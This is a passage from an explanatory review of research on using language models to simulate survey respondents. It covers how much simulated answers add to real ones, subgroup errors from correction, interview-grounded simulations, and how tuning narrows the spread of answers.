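Most of that improvement comes from the human answers, which would be unbiased without any simulation, so it is fairer to compare against the 100 human answers alone. By that comparison, the simulations increased the effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average, equivalent to one to seven extra respondents. The procedure set $\lambda$ to average values between 0.05 and 0.30, which gave the simulations little weight. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone.

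The gain was small because the simulated answers correlated only weakly with people's real answers. If $N$ is very large and $\lambda$ has its best value, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(y)(1-\rho^2)/n$, where $\rho$ is this correlation. The largest gain in effective sample size in the study, 14%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Doubling the effective sample size would take a correlation of 0.71. A simulation with perfect totals but no information about individuals would not reduce the variance. The models in this study were fairly small and are now old, so newer ones might do better.

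Applying a single correction to everyone can also increase the error for a subgroup. If a model's estimates are 10 points too high for half of the population and 2 points too high for the other half, subtracting the average error of 6 points leaves the first half 4 points too high and the second half 4 points too low. In the diet survey, correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

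Researchers can often get better estimates from real answers without simulating any. Kim used the kind of multilevel regression that corrected the Xbox poll. This method uses information from other groups to improve estimates for groups with few respondents. With 100 real respondents, it estimated habits within groups about as accurately as plain averages would with 384.

Simulated answers look most useful for groups with no real respondents. With 50 real people from other groups, the regression's estimates of the absent group's rates were off by an average of 11.1 points, compared with 14.4 for EXAONE's uncorrected answers. Adding Gemini's simulated rates to the regression as a predictor cut the error to 8.3 points. The regression uses the other groups to estimate how closely simulated and real rates move together, so simulated rates can help if they differ correctly between groups, even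 if they are all too high or too low. The gain shrank to 0.9 points with 800 real respondents, and EXAONE's answers helped much less than Gemini's. Kim designed this combination after the main comparison, so it needs testing on other surveys.

### Interviews instead of short profiles

Another remedy is to give the model much more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first posted in 2024 and since revised), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, and then completed surveys and experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer.

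| Information about each person | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

Predictions from the demographic profile were barely more accurate than always guessing each question's most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. Predictions from the interview alone were right 69.4% of the time. Richer information also lowered the average correlation between attitudes and ideology in the predictions from 0.57 to 0.38, still above the 0.26 found among the participants. Richer information did not improve predictions of choices in games with real money.

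These simulations are expensive, since each participant received $60 and gave up several hours. They also cover only people who agreed to take part. Park and colleagues matched the sample to the country on age, gender, race, region, education and party, but people who will talk to an AI for two hours may differ from others of the same age and party. Even perfect copies of the participants would preserve any such difference, as weighting did in the vaccine surveys.

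### Separating the causes

The interview study gives the clearest evidence about thin descriptions, because it changed only the information given to the model and kept the people, the questions and the model the same. Adding the interview and survey answers closed 57% of the gap in spread. A short profile limits how well any model can predict a person's answers, but it shrinks the spread only if the model gives much the same answer for everyone with that profile. A model that had learned the full range of opinion among 45-year-old Republican men could sample from it and get the spread right, while still being wrong about most of the individuals.

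The evidence on later tuning is strong for preference tuning. Ziaei used the same prompt before and after preference tuning on survey answers, and spread fell from 0.64 to 0.50. One likely reason is that the method amplifies small preferences. If the training pairs favour one answer over another by 55 to 45, fully optimised preference tuning multiplies the model's original odds between them by $(55/45)^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ limits how far the model can move from its starting point. With Ziaei's value of 0.05, that factor is about 55. A single pass through the data is unlikely to change the odds that much, but it pushes the model towards the overconfidence found in the temperature test.

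The much larger fall at instruction tuning, from 1.22 to 0.59, is harder to interpret. The untuned model cannot hold a conversation, so it received the persona and question as plain text to complete, while the tuned models received them as a chat. This change of format may explain some of the fall. Some of the untuned model's spread was probably also noise, since its answers were further from the real ones on average.

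No experiment here isolates the effect of uneven training text. Ziaei thinks it plausible that the text covers Nigeria or Ethiopia less well than Western countries, but did not measure this. Before instruction tuning, the model's answers had almost the same spread for the five Western countries (1.21) as for the other seven (1.22). After tuning, the spread was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. The similar spread before tuning counts against the idea that scarce text narrows the range of answers by itself. Scarce text could still matter indirectly, if the untuned model's answers for the least-covered countries were close to random and tuning replaced them with a stereotype. The prompts were also all in English, although many of the respondents had answered in other languages.

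Testing this properly would require training several models and deliberately varying the mix of authors in each model's training text. Developers would also need to know the mix of authors to reweight the training text.
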